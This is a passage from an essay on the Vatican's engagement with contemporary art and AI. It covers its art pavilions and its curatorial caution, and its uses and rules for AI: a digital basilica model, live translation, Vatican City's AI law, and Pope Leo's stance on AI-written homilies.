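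Plaza Lazo asked the Venice curators a similar question. In her introduction to the interview, she wrote that the conversation gestured "somewhat opaquely" towards new forms of essentialism, the belief that a kind of person or thing has a fixed nature. She asked how they had brought pop stars together with religion at a time when such beliefs were returning. Vickers and Obrist explained in reply how they chose the musicians. Earlier in the interview, though, Obrist had mentioned the Senegalese philosopher Souleymane Bachir Diagne, who argues that people need a common horizon but should not take it only from the West. Diagne's argument is a better answer to her question, because it treats what people share as something they have yet to work out.

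The Church can also reply that nobody can defend human beings without some idea of what they are. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is based on such an idea, and anyone who criticises the Vatican in the name of human freedom has one too. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Giuliano's concern, because having a view is different from asking people to join an alliance in which one partner's view is not open to discussion.

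### How open is the invitation?

Another possible reply is that, whatever its doctrines, the Vatican can't be imposing much in practice, because it now works with secular and non-Catholic artists and gives them open themes. The Venice pavilion is good evidence for this. Monk is a Buddhist, and Smith opened her first album by singing that Jesus died for somebody's sins but not hers. Yet Smith sang her own prayer to Mary in the friars' church when the pavilion opened, and Barucco was still delighted with it two months later.

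The claim is partly true of the triennial. Much of the work has no religious subject. The organisers don't give the artists' religions, so it's unclear how many are Catholic, but many are political or conceptual artists, such as Martha Rosler and Gordon Matta-Clark, rather than church painters. The Boston show was closer to the Church, since it featured a friar and a nun.

Many of the works are older than the triennial, however, so not every artist worked to a theme. Artists have some freedom when a curator borrows finished work, because she can't have told them what to put in it, but she can still avoid works that would embarrass the host.

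Empathy is an open theme, but the universities may avoid some subjects. Boston College's descriptions of the works don't mention abortion, same-sex marriage or the sexual abuse of children by priests. The abuse would be a natural subject for an exhibition about accompanying people who suffer, particularly in Boston, where the *Boston Globe* exposed the cover-up in 2002. The curator may have had other interests, and works in other cities may be more critical.

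The same caution applies to famous guests. The Church has worked with artists who offended it, but has been much slower to exhibit the works that caused offence. The Vatican invited Serrano to the Sistine Chapel but did not hang his crucifix there, and it put Cattelan's image of feet on a chapel without also showing his fallen pope. A fair test of Giuliano's criticism would be whether the Holy See ever shows a work that disputes its own view of what a human being is. Neither of its last two art pavilions clearly did.

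### How the Vatican uses AI

On 11 November 2024, Taiwan's embassy to the Holy See opened an exhibition of works by three Taiwanese artists who had used 3D scanning, virtual reality, machine learning and AI. Cardinals, including 84-year-old Silvano Tomasi, tried on the virtual reality headsets. Tolentino called the exhibition "intriguing and extremely innovative", according to the National Catholic Register (2024), and another Vatican department added it to the cultural calendar for the 2025 Jubilee, a holy year for pilgrims.

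This is weak evidence of what the Vatican thinks about AI art. Taiwan organised the show, and the Holy See is the only state in Europe that recognises it diplomatically, so a cardinal at the opening was likely to say something kind. Still, he chose to praise the innovation when he could have praised the artists' skill or the ambassador's hospitality. The show's listing in the Jubilee calendar also suggests that officials were comfortable with pilgrims seeing art made partly with AI.

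On the same day, the Vatican and Microsoft presented a digital model of St Peter's Basilica. A French company, Iconem, had taken more than 400,000 pictures of the building over several weeks, using drones and cameras. Software combined them into a three-dimensional copy, and AI helped to find cracks and missing mosaic pieces for staff to inspect. People who can't travel to Rome can explore the model online. In a sense, it is what Leo described in October, an image calculated from a huge number of other images. But it is a record of what Michelangelo, Bernini and thousands of craftsmen made, and nobody has presented it as a new work of art.

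In February 2026, the basilica announced live AI translation of its services into up to 60 languages. Worshippers scan a code with their phones to read or hear the translation. This helps the many worshippers who don't understand Italian, but nobody can check every sentence as the priest speaks. The added "whereas" in the English version of Leo's October speech shows that small errors matter in such texts.

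Vatican City, the state in which the Holy See is based, has had its own AI rules since January 2025. They prohibit systems that discriminate against people, manipulate them in ways that cause harm, or offend human dignity. They also prohibit uses that conflict with the Pope's mission. Judges may use AI to organise their work and do research, but they must interpret the law themselves. A commission oversees how the state uses AI. The rules apply only inside Vatican City, so they don't bind dioceses or Catholic universities elsewhere.

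Leo has been stricter about AI that speaks in a person's place. In an interview published in September 2025, he said he had refused a request to create an artificial version of him that would let anyone have a personal audience with the Pope on a website. In February 2026, he told the priests of Rome not to write their homilies with AI. He said that the brain needs exercise, as muscles do, and that giving a homily means sharing one's faith, which AI will never be able to do.

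### Does the Vatican practise what Leo preaches?

These uses follow a fairly consistent rule, although no Vatican document cited here states it this way. The Church accepts AI that helps people find, preserve or understand something a person made, but objects when AI replaces someone whose own voice matters. The translation system passes on the priest's words, whereas a generated homily would give the congregation words he had not thought through. A judge may use AI to search for cases but has to reach the verdict herself.

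This fits the encyclical, in which Leo calls AI a valuable tool and worries about people who settle for ready-made answers. It also fits the October speech if he meant machines that generate pictures by themselves. In Leo's view, a priest's homily and a painting should both come from somebody's life.

The rule does not settle how to treat an artist who uses AI to express her own ideas. The Taiwanese artists presumably had ideas and used AI to carry them out, and Herndon's choirs are real people who agreed to take part. Their work should be acceptable under the rule, and Vatican officials have accepted it in practice. Tolentino's compliment would be a mistake only under the strictest reading of the October speech, in which the machine is the maker whenever it produces the image. Even then, the compliment would show a change of position more than hypocrisy, because he made it almost two years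 before the speech, under a different pope.

The Vatican is more open to criticism over who supplies its AI. Leo writes in paragraph 110 of the encyclical that he wants to free the technology from monopolies, yet the Vatican's best-known AI project depends on Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world. Microsoft was also among the first to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Vatican's academy for bioethics launched in 2020. Vatican officials could argue that they have more influence over a company they work with, and the basilica may have had few other ways to process so many photographs. The basilica chose Translated, a much smaller firm based in Rome, for the translation system.
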